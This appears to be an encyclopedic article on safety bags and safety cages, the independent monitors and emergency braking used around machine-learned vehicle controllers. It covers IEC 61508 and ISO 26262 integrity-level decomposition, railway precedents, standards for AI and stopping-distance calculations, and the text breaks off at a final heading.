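# Safety bags and safety cages: independent emergency braking around learned controllers

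## What a safety bag is and what it is meant to guarantee

A safety bag is a separate device that watches an automatic controller and can stop or override it when an accident is about to happen. The name comes from industrial and railway safety, and car engineers call it a safety cage. Engineers have proposed safety bags as a way to use machine-learned controllers whose behaviour nobody can verify in advance.

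Suppose a neural network drives a car. It learned to drive from recorded examples, not from rules that an engineer wrote, and it turns camera images into commands for the steering, accelerator and brakes. The car also has a second unit with its own lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. This unit measures the gap to whatever is ahead and how fast that gap is closing, and it brakes when a collision is imminent. It cannot steer, plan a route or read road signs. Many ordinary cars already have a similar function, called automatic emergency braking (AEB).

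The network here is the *learned controller*, the machine-learned part that normally operates the system. The lidar unit is the *monitor*, a separate part that watches the controller or its surroundings and can trigger a protective action. A *safety bag* is a monitor together with its power to block, replace or stop the controller, so a unit that only recorded near misses would not be a safety bag.

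*Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) uses a similar car as an example, in which AI image analysis handles adaptive cruise control and blind-spot warnings, while lidar or radar with simple rule-based logic prevents collisions. If the AI behaves oddly, the collision function will probably activate more often than it should. Winther and Fredriksen class that as a reliability problem, which usually needs much less rigorous assurance than a safety problem. This kind of layering is old. Nuclear plants have separate systems that shut the reactor down, and railway signals go to "stop" when the equipment detects a fault.

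### Why testing and code review do not verify a learned controller

Safety engineers usually come to trust a program by reading and testing it. ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard for electronics and software, prescribes software inspections and measurements of how much of the code the tests have executed. The *integrity level* determines how strictly a developer must apply such methods. ISO 26262 has four levels, ASIL A to ASIL D, which engineers assign according to how often a dangerous situation arises, how well a driver could control it and how bad the outcome would be. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard on which ISO 26262 is based, has SIL 1 to SIL 4.

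Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, reviewed the research on verifying machine learning and held a series of workshops with car industry experts in Sweden. They concluded that source code review and exhaustive coverage testing do not apply to deep neural networks, because no engineer writes down the network's behaviour. It is spread over what may be hundreds of millions of numerical weights. A reviewer can find no mistakes in the short program that multiplies and adds those weights and still not know whether the car will brake for a cyclist in fog. Measuring how much code the tests have executed helps just as little, because almost every image runs through the same lines.

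That leaves testing the network from outside, as a black box. The difficulty is the number of runs required. If a system fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To have confidence C that the true failure rate is below p, a tester therefore needs about −ln(1 − C)/p consecutive runs without a failure. The first edition of IEC 61508 (2000), available in full as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (2009), gives figures that fit this formula: 300 runs for a failure rate of one in a hundred at 95% confidence, and 690,000 runs for one in a hundred thousand at 99.9%.

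Safety functions often have to do far better than that. In the current edition of the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the most ambitious target for a single system in continuous operation is one dangerous failure in a billion hours. At 95% confidence, the formula requires three billion hours without a failure. One car driving day and night would need about 340,000 years, and a thousand cars would need 340. Even a target a hundred times less strict would take one car more than 3,000 years. A fleet of a million could collect the three billion hours in about four months, but only by carrying passengers before the evidence existed. The 2000 edition also accepts operating history only for exactly identified versions under a known pattern of use, so every retraining of the network puts the earlier hours in doubt. Winther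 and Fredriksen trace the general result to two 1993 papers, by Butler and Finelli and by Littlewood and Strigini. They add that some statistical strategies reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

Mathematical proof would avoid the counting. Winther and Fredriksen consider it very attractive because of the trust it would give, but impractical for networks with many parameters.

### Safe, not necessarily correct

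The 2000 edition of IEC 61508 describes a safety bag as an external monitor on an independent computer, built to a different specification, whose only job is to ensure that the main computer performs "safe, not necessarily correct, actions". The monitor runs continuously. If the main computer is heading for a potentially hazardous state, either the monitor or the main computer has to bring the system back to a safe one. The stated aim is to protect against faults that remain in the software after development, including faults in the specification. The monitor needs a different specification because two programs that follow the same flawed one will both contain the flaw.

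A *hazard* is a situation that leads to harm unless something intervenes. A *safe state* is a condition in which the system can remain without causing harm, such as a car stopped off the road. The *safe region* is the set of situations from which a protective action can still prevent the accident. A *fallback controller* is a simple, trusted controller that takes over when the monitor intervenes and stopping is not enough.

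Driving correctly means reading signs, giving way, predicting what pedestrians will do, merging at a sensible speed and arriving at the right address. Nobody has written a complete specification of it, which is a large part of why developers use machine learning. For a unit that can only brake, safe driving means little more than keeping the distance to the obstacle greater than the distance the car needs to stop. A car can meet this condition and still miss its exit or drive at half the speed limit.

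A monitor with such a small task can be a small program. According to CASS (2023), a guide for assessors of software under IEC 61508, keeping the safety-related part of the software small leaves less room for mistakes and makes testing easier. Under the guide, developers who use a separate monitor should provide evidence that it covers the minimum safety requirements, a much shorter list than everything the system should do.

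*Diverse Monitor Techniques in Functional Safety* (Houtermans, 2025) gives an example from the chemical industry in which a main program calculates how fast a pump should dose a chemical, using demand, temperature and a complex control law. Every ten milliseconds, a monitor checks that the program's message has arrived intact, that the proposed flow is below a fixed maximum, that it has not risen too steeply since the last cycle, and that liquid is moving when the pump is supposed to be running. If every check passes, the monitor opens a gate for that cycle. Otherwise it turns the pump off. The monitor has no model of the chemistry, so a main program that delivered half the required dose all day would pass every check. Whether that is harmless depends on the plant.

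The pump monitor checks commands before they take effect, while the braking unit in the car monitors the state of the world after they do. Winther and Fredriksen draw attention to this choice because it determines how much a learned controller can contribute. A monitor that filters commands blocks any command outside its rules, even one that is better than those the rules allow. If the state changes slowly enough, monitoring it instead lets the controller act without interference until the last possible moment.

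### From a railway interlocking to the car

The best-known early safety bag was developed for a railway interlocking, which prevents a station's signals and points (the movable rails that send a train one way or the other) from being set in ways that could let trains collide. ITT-Austria, later Alcatel Austria, began developing an electronic interlocking called ELEKTRA in 1985. *Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems* (Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher, 1987) specified a safety module whose sole task was to guarantee the safety of such a system. The module was a production system, a then-common form of AI made up of if-then rules, and was written in the AI language OPS83. The prototype for ELEKTRA was to hold some 100 to 200 safety assertions. One such rule might forbid a green signal while a train occupies the track beyond it.

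In ELEKTRA the AI checked conventional software, the reverse of the arrangement in the car. But the two kinds of AI have little in common technically. A signalling engineer can read two hundred if-then rules one at a time and dispute any of them, which nobody can do with the weights of a neural network. In both designs, the part that people can inspect checks the part that they find harder to trust.

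Kantz and Koza report in *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (1995) that the first ELEKTRA installation started operating in 1989 and that about fifteen were running by the time they wrote. They describe two channels that engineers built differently so that one design mistake would be unlikely to appear in both (design diversity), with triplicated equipment to keep trains moving when hardware broke. In January 2002, Alcatel handed over an ELEKTRA system with 188 points at the marshalling yard in Wels, according to Progressive Railroading's *Austrian Railways selects Alcatel for electronic interlocking system* (2002). The company called it the largest electronic interlocking in operation in Austria. These installations are good evidence that a railway was willing to run trains on the design, but weaker evidence about the safety channel, because we can't tell from the number of installations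 how many dangerous commands that channel stopped.

The safety bag entry in the 2000 edition of IEC 61508 has one reference, a 1986 conference paper titled *Using AI Techniques to Improve Software Safety*. The committee was not enthusiastic about AI in general. A few pages later in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a note in the entry on correcting faults with artificial intelligence refers the reader to "negative recommendations" about doing so.

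The second edition of IEC 61508, which replaced the first in 2010, changed the name from "safety bag" to "diverse monitor". The University of Edinburgh's lecture slides *IEC 61508 Techniques* (2024) list "diverse monitor" among the standard's architectural techniques, in the position where the 2000 edition has "safety bag". The meaning seems to have widened too. The old entry requires an independent computer, but Houtermans, who cites the same clause number in the 2010 edition, describes a monitor on the same computer as the program it checks. That monitor has its own memory area, its own clock and sole control over the safety output. Houtermans treats a separate computer as the stronger variant. A product's "diverse monitor" may therefore run on the same computer or on a separate one.

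Car makers turned to safety cages as much because of certification as because of accidents. Shortly before ISO 26262 appeared, Heckemann, Gesell and colleagues (2011) warned in *Safe automotive software* that safety certification could be very complex or even impossible for driver assistance systems that rely on complicated algorithms. They proposed a reference architecture with "adaptive software safety cages", meant to make formal verification possible and, by combining data from several sensors, to reduce the safety requirements on the vehicle's control systems. This appeals to manufacturers because the strict requirements apply to the cage, while the complicated function inside it can meet milder ones. Safety standards use the term integrity-level decomposition for this approach. Seven years later, Borg and colleagues recommended safety cage architectures for deep neural networks, which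 are even harder to certify.

### The containment claim and its seven premises

In aviation, *runtime assurance* is the general name for keeping an untrusted function safe by monitoring it during operation. A well-known pattern for doing this is the Simplex architecture, in which a simple controller is ready to take over from a complex one. Winther and Fredriksen boldly state the idea behind such designs, that engineers can document the safety of a system that contains AI without assuring the safety of the AI itself. They add that because these designs treat the AI as a black box, it does not really matter whether it keeps learning after release.

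They apply this to two kinds of existing plant. In the first, a verified safety function already works independently of the control system. Engineers can then add a learned controller and a monitor that decides in every control cycle whether the learned controller or the old control logic runs the next one. The monitor is there for reliability, and the safety argument needs little more than proof that the two additions cannot disturb the old safety function. In the second kind of plant, safety is part of the control logic, with no separate safety function as a backup. Safety then depends on the monitor and the old logic together, and the engineers have to substantiate three claims that Winther first set out in 2006. The monitor must detect that the system has left defined bounds and hand over control before the state becomes unsafe. The old logic must then be able to avoid the unsafe state.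 Neither the learned controller nor the monitor may cause the old logic to fail.

A safety bag's performance depends on its coverage and how often it raises false alarms. *Coverage* is the share of hazards created by the controller that the monitor prevents from becoming accidents. A *false alarm* is an intervention when none was needed. If the controller creates h hazards per hour and coverage is c, the monitor fails to prevent h × (1 − c) accidents per hour, and false alarms may cause more. With one hazard every thousand hours and 99% coverage, for example, the monitor fails to prevent one accident every hundred thousand hours.

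The general containment claim is that a simple, verified monitor keeps the risk of accidents acceptably low even though nobody has verified the controller. Winther's three claims summarize what this requires. For instance, detecting the breach and handing over in time requires a boundary that someone has calculated, a sensor that works and permission to intervene. Written out in full, the containment claim has seven premises, all of which must hold at once.

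1. The monitor is separate from the controller. In the car this means a sensor, a computer, a power supply and a path to the brakes that the network cannot disturb. The danger is a *common-cause failure*, one cause that disables both controller and monitor at once.

2. Engineers can calculate the boundary of the safe region. For any speed, road surface and obstacle, there has to be an answer to the question of when braking must begin at the latest.

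3. A protective action that starts at the boundary works. The brakes deliver the force that the calculation assumed, and the car ends up in a state where it can remain without causing harm.

4. The monitor detects the hazard. An obstacle that the lidar misses, or registers half a second late, lies outside the protection however good the brakes are.

5. The monitor has the authority to act. Its designers have not limited its braking, delayed it or switched it off in certain situations for fear of false alarms.

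6. The protection survives changes in the controller. Coverage that engineers measured with last year's network still holds for this year's, which may drive faster, follow more closely or make mistakes of a different kind.

7. The hazards that matter are of the kind the monitor covers. A unit that brakes for obstacles ahead offers nothing against a network that steers the car off an empty mountain road.

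## Dividing safety duties between the controller and the monitor

Car makers who want the strict requirements to fall mainly on the monitor have to follow ISO 26262's rules for integrity-level (ASIL) decomposition. Above all, they have to show that no single failure defeats both the controller and the monitor.

### Splitting an ASIL D requirement

When a neural network drives a car and a lidar unit can brake it, the hazard is that the car fails to brake for an obstacle ahead.

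The engineers first rate this hazard for severity, exposure and controllability. A collision at speed can kill (S3), cars meet obstacles on most journeys (E4), and no driver will step in because nobody is watching the road (C3). Each rating is the highest on its scale, and together they give ASIL D. Lowering any one of them by one step would give ASIL C. The engineers must rate the car as if it had no safety mechanisms, so they cannot give the hazard a lower rating because the car has a monitor.

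They then write a safety goal that the car must brake in time for an obstacle in its path. The goal is rated ASIL D, and so is every component that could violate it. At this stage that includes the neural network, and nobody knows how to develop a neural network to that level.

The decomposition replaces the single requirement with two redundant ones, each of which would achieve the goal by itself. The network must brake in time for obstacles, and the monitor must brake at full force when the gap shrinks to the stopping distance. The engineers can label the network's requirement QM(D) and the monitor's D(D). QM stands for quality management, meaning an ordinary, well-run development process without the special methods of ISO 26262. The letter in brackets records the original level, ASIL D, because the engineers must still test and assess the combined system and meet the target for random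 hardware failures at that level.

ISO 26262 permits these splits:

| Original level | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | D(D) and QM(D), C(D) and A(D), B(D) and B(D) |
| ASIL C | C(C) and QM(C), B(C) and A(C) |
| ASIL B | B(B) and QM(B), A(B) and A(B) |
| ASIL A | A(A) and QM(A) |

If QM counts as 0, A as 1 and so on up to D as 4, each pair adds up to the original level. ISO 26262 doesn't define the levels as numbers, so this is only a memory aid. But the addition would make sense if each level cut the probability of failure by a constant factor, since the probabilities of independent failures multiply.

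Unintended acceleration is handled the same way. The network's torque requests are rated QM(D), and a monitor rated D(D) cuts the motor when the torque is too high. Engine makers have long used a similar scheme, which German manufacturers standardised as the E-Gas monitoring concept. A second layer of software uses the accelerator pedal position to calculate the most torque the driver could want, and shuts off the power if the engine delivers more. A separate chip checks that the processor is still running this comparison properly. When a network drives the car, there is no pedal input to give the monitor an independent measure of the intended torque, so it has to judge the acceleration by its physical effects, such as a closing gap.

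### What the split saves

If society will tolerate one accident per hundred million hours of driving, testers would need about 300 million hours without an accident to show, at 95% confidence, that the whole car meets that limit.

Suppose the network creates at most one hazard in 100,000 hours and the monitor fails on at most one hazard in a thousand. Multiplying these figures gives the same accident rate. Testers can support the network's figure with 300,000 hazard-free hours, which a thousand cars driving day and night would complete in under two weeks. To support the monitor's figure, they need 3,000 successful emergency stops in a row, which is reasonable for a test track.

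IEC 61508 has a rule for industrial plants that fits this reasoning. If developers don't treat a control system as safety-related, they may not claim a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours, and they need data to support the rate they claim. Even an unverified controller therefore needs a measured hazard rate.

The saving is real only if the two failures are independent. It also assumes that the monitor handles the obstacles this network encounters as well as it handles those on a test track.

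### What has to be separate

ISO 26262 treats freedom from interference and independence as separate properties. Freedom from interference means that a fault in one part cannot spread to the other, as it would if the network's program overwrote the monitor's memory. Independence, which a decomposition requires, also rules out common-cause failures. Engineers look for violations with a dependent failure analysis, in which they examine what would happen if each thing the two parts share failed.

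A small shared failure rate can outweigh everything else. If s is the rate of failures that create a hazard and disable the monitor at the same time, the accident rate is no longer h × (1 − c), the hazard rate times the share that the monitor misses, but about

h × (1 − c) + s.

With the figures above, the first term is one in a hundred million. If the network and the monitor share a power supply that fails once in a million hours, and each failure causes an accident, s is a hundred times larger than the first term, so even a perfect monitor would barely change the total.

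The following table gives one such failure for each thing that the two parts might share.

| Shared item | A common-cause failure | How engineers separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The list of obstacles omits objects lying flat on the road, so neither part reacts to a fallen ladder | They derive the monitor's specification directly from the hazard |
| Sensors | Spray from a lorry covers the one lidar that supplies both parts | They give the monitor its own sensor, preferably of a different type |
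| Software | A shared library miscalculates time stamps, and both parts place the car ahead too far away | Another team writes the monitor's code without that library |
| Processor | The chip overheats and stops | They put the monitor on its own chip |
| Power | A fuse blows, and both computers shut down | They give the monitor a second supply with its own fuse |
| Actuator path | The network's computer floods the data line with messages, and no brake command arrives | They give the monitor its own line to the brakes |

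The learned controller and the monitor cannot be fully separated, because both depend on the same tyres and probably on the same brake discs. Any shared component keeps the undivided ASIL D, so the split relieves the learned controller of the strictest requirements, but the brakes must still meet them.

Separate hardware also costs money, so some monitors run on the same computer as the program they check. The 2025 draft of IEC 61508's software part has an annex on techniques for keeping such programs independent, both spatially, so that one cannot alter another's data, and temporally, so that one cannot use up processor time another needs. These techniques address interference between programs but don't help when the chip itself stops, so a monitor on a shared chip needs an outside device, such as a hardware timer that switches the system to the safe state when the computer stops sending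 signals.

### The railway precedent

Railways have divided duties in this way for more than half a century. On London's Victoria line, which opened in 1968, automatic equipment drove the trains between stations. Separate equipment on the train picked up coded electrical pulses from the rails. If the code stopped, the emergency brake came on, whatever the driving equipment was doing.

The modern form is automatic train protection. An on-board computer receives the distance the train may travel and the speed limits and gradients along the way. It uses these and the train's braking performance to calculate the highest permissible speed at every point, and brakes if the measured speed exceeds it. The protection computer works the same way whether the driver is a human or a separate system called automatic train operation, which accelerates the train and stops it at the platform. Railways usually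 require the protection system to meet SIL 4, the highest safety integrity level, and set much lower requirements for the automatic driver. An automatic driver that brakes too late for a station will usually overshoot the platform, which inconveniences passengers but seldom endangers them.

Train emergency brakes also protect against power loss. They need energy or air pressure to stay off, so a broken wire or a burst pipe stops the train. A car's brakes have to be actively applied, so a monitor that loses power can't brake, which is its only protective action.

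Trains are therefore a good precedent for dividing duties and giving the protection system final authority. They are a poorer precedent for detecting hazards, because a car's monitor has to find every obstacle itself. On a railway, the signalling system detects which stretches of track are occupied and sends this information to the train. Train protection doesn't normally look for obstacles such as fallen trees, and driverless metros rely on tunnels, fences and platform doors to keep the track clear.

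Railway engineers are now considering machine learning in their software. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment to the European railway software standard EN 50716, offers guidance on its use but leaves the standard's core technical requirements unchanged. The draft went out for comment in April 2026.

### What the standards allow for AI

In January 2024 ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI and functional safety, known as TR 5469. India adopted the identical text as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It offers guidance and contains no binding requirements. It covers three uses of AI:

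- AI inside a safety function, such as a neural network that detects people near a machine and stops it.
- Non-AI safety functions that keep AI-controlled equipment safe.
- AI as a tool for designing and developing safety functions.

In a safety bag, non-AI safety functions should supervise the learned controller. TR 5469 describes architectures in which a supervisor can switch to a simple backup controller, take a harmless action such as turning the power off, or confine the AI to a safe subset of actions. Engineers sometimes call this last design a safety cage. TR 5469 also warns that simple output limits can be so tight that the learned component ends up imitating the limiter, which removes the reason for having it. Output limits are usually unsuitable for anything with momentum, because a car may already be going too fast to stop when it receives a harmless command. The monitor may itself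 use AI, but its developers then have to consider whether it is independent enough of the system it checks.

How much assurance the learned controller needs depends on an example classification in the same document. It sorts AI technology into classes according to how well developers can assure it. Class I technology fits the existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III no adequate methods are known. Deep learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III. A separate scale describes how the developers use the AI, and two of its levels matter for a safety bag:

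- *Level D* applies when the AI is outside the safety function and has no effect on it, thanks to segregation and control of its behaviour. Developers can then use the existing approach to risk reduction for any class of AI, and the AI may go on learning in operation.
- *Level C* applies when the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. Learning has to end before release, and for Class III technology there is no known way to reduce the risk enough.

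Winther and Fredriksen's claim that it does not really matter whether the AI keeps learning fits Level D. But TR 5469's example of Level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. A network that drives a car does this, because the monitor has to brake more often when the network drives worse. Separate computers and power supplies don't change this, because the network affects the monitor through the surrounding traffic. If an assessor applies the example literally, the car belongs at Level C, and its developers still have to address the network even if the car has a safety bag.

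The developers could reply that they designed the monitor for the highest demand rate the network could plausibly cause. This is a fair answer, but they would need evidence of how often the network creates hazards. They would not have to prove that the network drives correctly, which is a far stronger requirement, but they could not treat it as a black box either.

ISO and IEC are turning the report into a technical specification, TS 22440. Part 1 will set requirements, and its scope still includes non-AI safety functions around a system that uses AI, according to the German standards body's entry for it (DIN, *Artificial intelligence*). BSI, the British standards body, reports that AI and functional safety specialists are writing the series in a joint working group. Part 3 contains worked examples. Comments on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, the latest step recorded (ISO/IEC,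 *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*).

The third edition of IEC 61508 is not out yet either, so the 2010 edition still applies. Albania's standards directorate lists the final text of the software part as registered for formal approval on 1 June 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives an expected date of early 2027 for the new edition. IEC has added requirements on common-cause failures to the part on hardware and systems.

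### Failures without a fault

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a program that departs from its specification. But a neural network can miss a pedestrian even when the hardware and code work as intended, because it isn't good enough at recognising people in some lighting conditions.

ISO 21448 covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. Engineers first define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is supposed to drive. They then look for conditions that expose a weakness, such as a low sun behind a pedestrian. They improve the function or narrow the domain, and repeat the process until the remaining risk is acceptable. The aim is to reduce both known and unknown dangerous scenarios. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*,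 point out that this process takes a long time and cannot ensure that engineers find every relevant scenario.

The monitor needs this analysis as much as the network does. A D(D) label means the monitor's developers worked rigorously to prevent and control faults, but a fault-free lidar unit can still receive too little light back from a black car.

Car makers also have a document specifically for AI, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024). According to Hess and colleagues, it requires AI components to be surrounded by supervisory and limiting logic, and this logic may include a non-AI backup. ISO is planning an 8800 series on the risks of AI errors in road vehicles.

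### Ladkin's objection

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, argues that TR 5469 misdescribes the AI in many control systems. In the wording Ladkin quotes, AI consists of a model, which holds knowledge, and an algorithm, which uses the model to produce something like a prediction. Ladkin calls such a model an oracle because the rest of the system queries it.

Ladkin contrasts this with adaptive flight control. In the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 whose neural network adjusted the controls so that the pilot could fly normally after the aircraft lost some of its control surfaces. Such a controller's commands move the aircraft, and the movement changes the sensor measurements that return to the controller. In the wording Ladkin quotes, the algorithm has no safety role beyond working correctly. In the aircraft, a wrong command from the controller can cause an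 accident. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 does not adequately address the safety of adaptive controllers.

Part of this objection no longer applies. Ladkin seems to have quoted a draft, since TR 5469 as published has a different description, in which a model such as a neural network computes its output from inputs and from parameters acquired in training. This fits a network in a control loop well enough, since the weights are the parameters and the output can be a steering command or a prediction. The point about feedback still applies. According to a note in the published text, its main diagram leaves out the feedback loops of AI systems that are tightly bound into decision loops or change the real-world situation, and a network driving a car does both.

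An external monitor avoids much of the problem because its safety argument doesn't depend on how the network works inside. Ladkin would put additional safety functions between the controller and the actuators, where a monitor that filters commands belongs. But Ladkin presumes that these functions would get their information from the controller's own model of the surroundings. A monitor connected this way would share every sensing error in that model. The lidar unit avoids this by measuring the gap itself.

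Feedback can still cause trouble, as a textbook cruise control in Ladkin's paper helps to show. Let r be the requested speed, y the actual speed and w the slope of the road. Without feedback, the throttle depends only on the requested speed, and the result is

y = r − 5w.

A slope of 1 slows the car by 5. With feedback, the throttle depends on the difference between the requested speed and the actual speed, multiplied by 100:

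y = 10 × (100 × (r − y) − 0.5w), which gives y = (1000r − 5w)/1001.

With feedback, the same slope slows the car by only 0.005, because the controller cancels whatever holds the car back. It would respond to the monitor's braking as it does to a steep hill. If the monitor applies the brakes while the controller still commands the motor, the controller will add power until the motor reaches its limit. A network that has learned to hold its speed may well do the same. The monitor therefore needs a way to cut the motor as well as separate wiring to the brakes.

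### Safety filters and the risk calculation

Hess and colleagues, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), ask where a safety bag enters the calculations that the standards require. They study *safety filters*, which leave a controller alone while the system is inside a set of provably safe states and intervene to keep it there. They write the risk from a hazard as a product:

risk = R(HB) × P(E|HB) × P(C|E) × P(S|C)

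R(HB) is the rate of hazardous behaviour. P(E|HB) is the probability that such behaviour leads to a critical event, P(C|E) is the probability that the event cannot be controlled, and P(S|C) is the probability that an uncontrolled event causes severe harm. Suppose a network behaves hazardously once in a thousand hours, one case in ten becomes critical, the filter fails in one critical event in a thousand, and half of those failures cause severe harm. Multiplying these values gives five cases of severe harm per hundred million hours.

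The filter mainly changes P(C|E). If that probability were zero, the product would be zero however badly the network drove, which is the strongest form of the containment claim. Hess and colleagues show that this would require perfect measurement and complete knowledge of the dangerous states and every possible disturbance, so real filters can only reduce the probability.

Controllability has a wider meaning in this product than in ISO 26262. The standard's controllability rating concerns what drivers and other people can do, and engineers assign it before they consider any safety mechanism. A filter therefore can't lower a hazard from ASIL D to ASIL B, but it can be how the car meets ASIL D.

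Hess and colleagues also question how much work a filter saves. Engineers still have to identify the hazards and define the operational design domain, because a filter enforces only specified limits. Proving that the safe set is safe can also take about as much effort as validating the controller itself, depending on the number of variables and the uncertainty of the model. Dividing the duties is therefore most attractive when the monitor has a simple task. When a car brakes in a straight line for a stationary obstacle, the safe set depends mainly on the gap and the speed. A monitor that could also steer around the obstacle would have to account for the car's sideways position, its heading, the grip of its tyres and the traffic in the next lane, and would be much harder to build to ASIL D.

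## Calculating the last moment to brake

A monitor that can only brake has to act before the gap shrinks to the stopping distance. For a car driving straight at a stationary obstacle, that distance is easy to calculate. The calculation is harder when it has to account for other road users, steering and quantities that the monitor cannot measure.

### Stopping distance

Let v be the car's speed, t the delay before the brakes take effect and a the deceleration once they do. During the delay the car covers v·t. It then needs v/a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). The stopping distance is

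d = v·t + v²/(2a).

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) with a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car travels 4.2 m before it starts to slow. At 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, it needs another 12.1 m, so it stops in about 16 m. If the road allows only 4 m/s², the total is about 28 m. At 100 km/h and 8 m/s², the total is about 57 m, because doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance.

Brakes don't reach full force at once, so t has to include the build-up. *Study of the Application of Steering Support Systems*, by Esquer, Aparicio and colleagues, uses a braking profile for a compact car in which nothing happens for 0.065 seconds, then the deceleration rises at a constant rate to 10 m/s² over 0.4 seconds. The 0.4-second build-up adds about as much distance as 0.2 seconds without braking. With an effective delay of 0.265 seconds, the simple formula gives 18.3 m at 60 km/h, and the full profile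 gives 18.2 m. A total delay of 0.3 seconds therefore leaves very little time for sensing and computing, and a real monitor may well need more.

The same formula works for an obstacle moving away at constant speed, with the closing speed in place of v. A car at 100 km/h approaching a lorry from behind at 60 km/h has a closing speed of 40 km/h and can wait until it is about 11 m behind the lorry to brake.

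### Time to collision

Engineers often state the last moment as a time. The time to collision (TTC) is the gap divided by the closing speed, or the time until impact if neither party changes speed. Dividing the stopping distance by v gives the TTC at which braking has to begin:

TTC = t + v/(2a).

This value rises with speed and falls with grip. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the last moment to brake for a stationary obstacle is:

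| Speed | At 8 m/s² | At 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 7 m, 0.8 s | 11 m, 1.3 s |
| 50 km/h | 16 m, 1.2 s | 28 m, 2.0 s |
| 100 km/h | 57 m, 2.0 s | 105 m, 3.8 s |

A monitor with a fixed threshold of 1.2 seconds would stop the car just in time at 50 km/h on the dry road. At 100 km/h the car would start braking 33 m from the obstacle and hit it at 69 km/h. A threshold of 3.8 seconds would be early enough for every case in the table, but at 30 km/h on a dry road the monitor would brake 32 m from an obstacle when 7 m is enough, and on a city street there is nearly always something within 32 m.

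Published thresholds differ widely, partly because researchers measure different things. The survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) lists one model that starts an evasive manoeuvre at 0.75 seconds and another that uses 5 seconds with a two-dimensional version of TTC.

Designers can avoid the problem by adding the stopping distance to the rule. In the emergency braking system that Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues (2021), in *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, used as a test case, the controller calculates the TTC and also a warning index:

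warning index = (gap − stopping distance) / (v × 2 s).

The denominator is the distance the car covers while an average driver reacts. The car brakes lightly if one of the two values falls to its threshold and fully if both do. Mihalascu's *How Does Automatic Emergency Braking Know When To Stop?* describes production systems, too, as more sophisticated than a countdown, since they allow for changing paths, measurement errors and the chance that the driver will still react.

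TTC has another weakness. If two cars drive at the same speed, the closing speed is zero and the TTC is infinite, even if they are 5 m apart at 100 km/h. If the car in front then brakes hard, the car behind covers 8 m before its own brakes take effect.

### Braking or steering

Braking isn't the only way to avoid an obstacle. If a car accelerates sideways at a rate b, it moves y metres to the side in √(2y/b) seconds. A sidestep of 1.8 m, about the width of a car, at 7 m/s² takes 0.72 seconds at any speed. The time needed for braking, v/(2a), grows with speed. Leaving out the delay, which affects both manoeuvres, the two times are equal when

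v = 2a·√(2y/b).

If a car can brake at 8 m/s² and is travelling faster than 11.5 m/s (about 41 km/h), there is a period when it can no longer stop before the obstacle but can still steer around it.

The result depends strongly on the width of the sidestep. Ackermann, Isermann and colleagues, in *Collision avoidance with automatic braking and swerving*, calculate a crossover of 71.6 km/h for a full-lane sidestep of 3.6 m and braking at 9.81 m/s². Their formula leaves out the 0.1-second steering delay they allow for elsewhere. Including it raises the crossover to about 79 km/h.

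The formula also underestimates the distance needed to steer around an obstacle, because sideways acceleration takes time to build up. Esquer and colleagues simulated lane changes between 10 and 120 km/h with limits on the steering angle, the steering speed and the sideways acceleration. For a stationary car directly ahead, the speed above which steering could start later than braking lay between 50 and 60 km/h. At 60 km/h, the car had to start steering at least 16.8 m before the obstacle or braking at least 18.2 m before it. When the two cars overlapped by only half their width, steering could already start later than braking at 50 km/h. But with a pedestrian running across the road at 8 km/h, steering failed to avoid a collision at every speed they tried, while braking worked up to 40 km/h.

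Comparisons that favour steering sometimes use the wrong time for braking. The abstract of an SAE paper, *trajectory planning and steering control for evasive steering assist*, compares about 2 seconds for steering with 5 seconds for stopping from 30 m/s at 6 m/s². The car does need 5 seconds to stop, but it travels 75 m in that time, a distance it would cover in 2.5 seconds at its original speed. The last moment to brake is therefore 2.5 seconds before the collision, and steering can start only about half a second later.

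The crossover creates a dilemma for a monitor that can only brake. Suppose the learned controller is driving at 80 km/h towards a broken-down car and plans to change lanes. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the last moment to brake comes 37 m before the obstacle and the last moment to steer comes 23 m before it. If the monitor brakes at 37 m, it interrupts a lane change that might have worked. If it waits until 23 m to see whether the controller steers, and brakes only when the controller doesn't, the car hits the obstacle at about 56 km/h.

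Designers calculate the last moment to brake in different ways. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) describes four algorithms for protecting cyclists and pedestrians. One brakes fully only when neither the car nor the cyclist could still swerve out of the way, and another ignores what the cyclist could do. A third steers when braking can no longer prevent the collision. If steering can't prevent it either, the car brakes to reduce the impact speed.

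The system designed by Ackermann and colleagues also has to check the next lane before it swerves. Radars at the rear corners detect traffic there, and at the last moment to brake, the system has to predict whether the lane will still be free at the last moment to steer. In one simulated case, a car drove at 100 km/h towards another at 25 km/h. When a third car approached in the left lane at 120 km/h, the system waited and then swerved. When the third car approached at 150 km/h, the system braked at once, although the lane was still free at that moment. For a monitor that has to meet ASIL D, the simpler choice is to brake at the stopping distance and accept some interrupted lane changes.

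### Following another car

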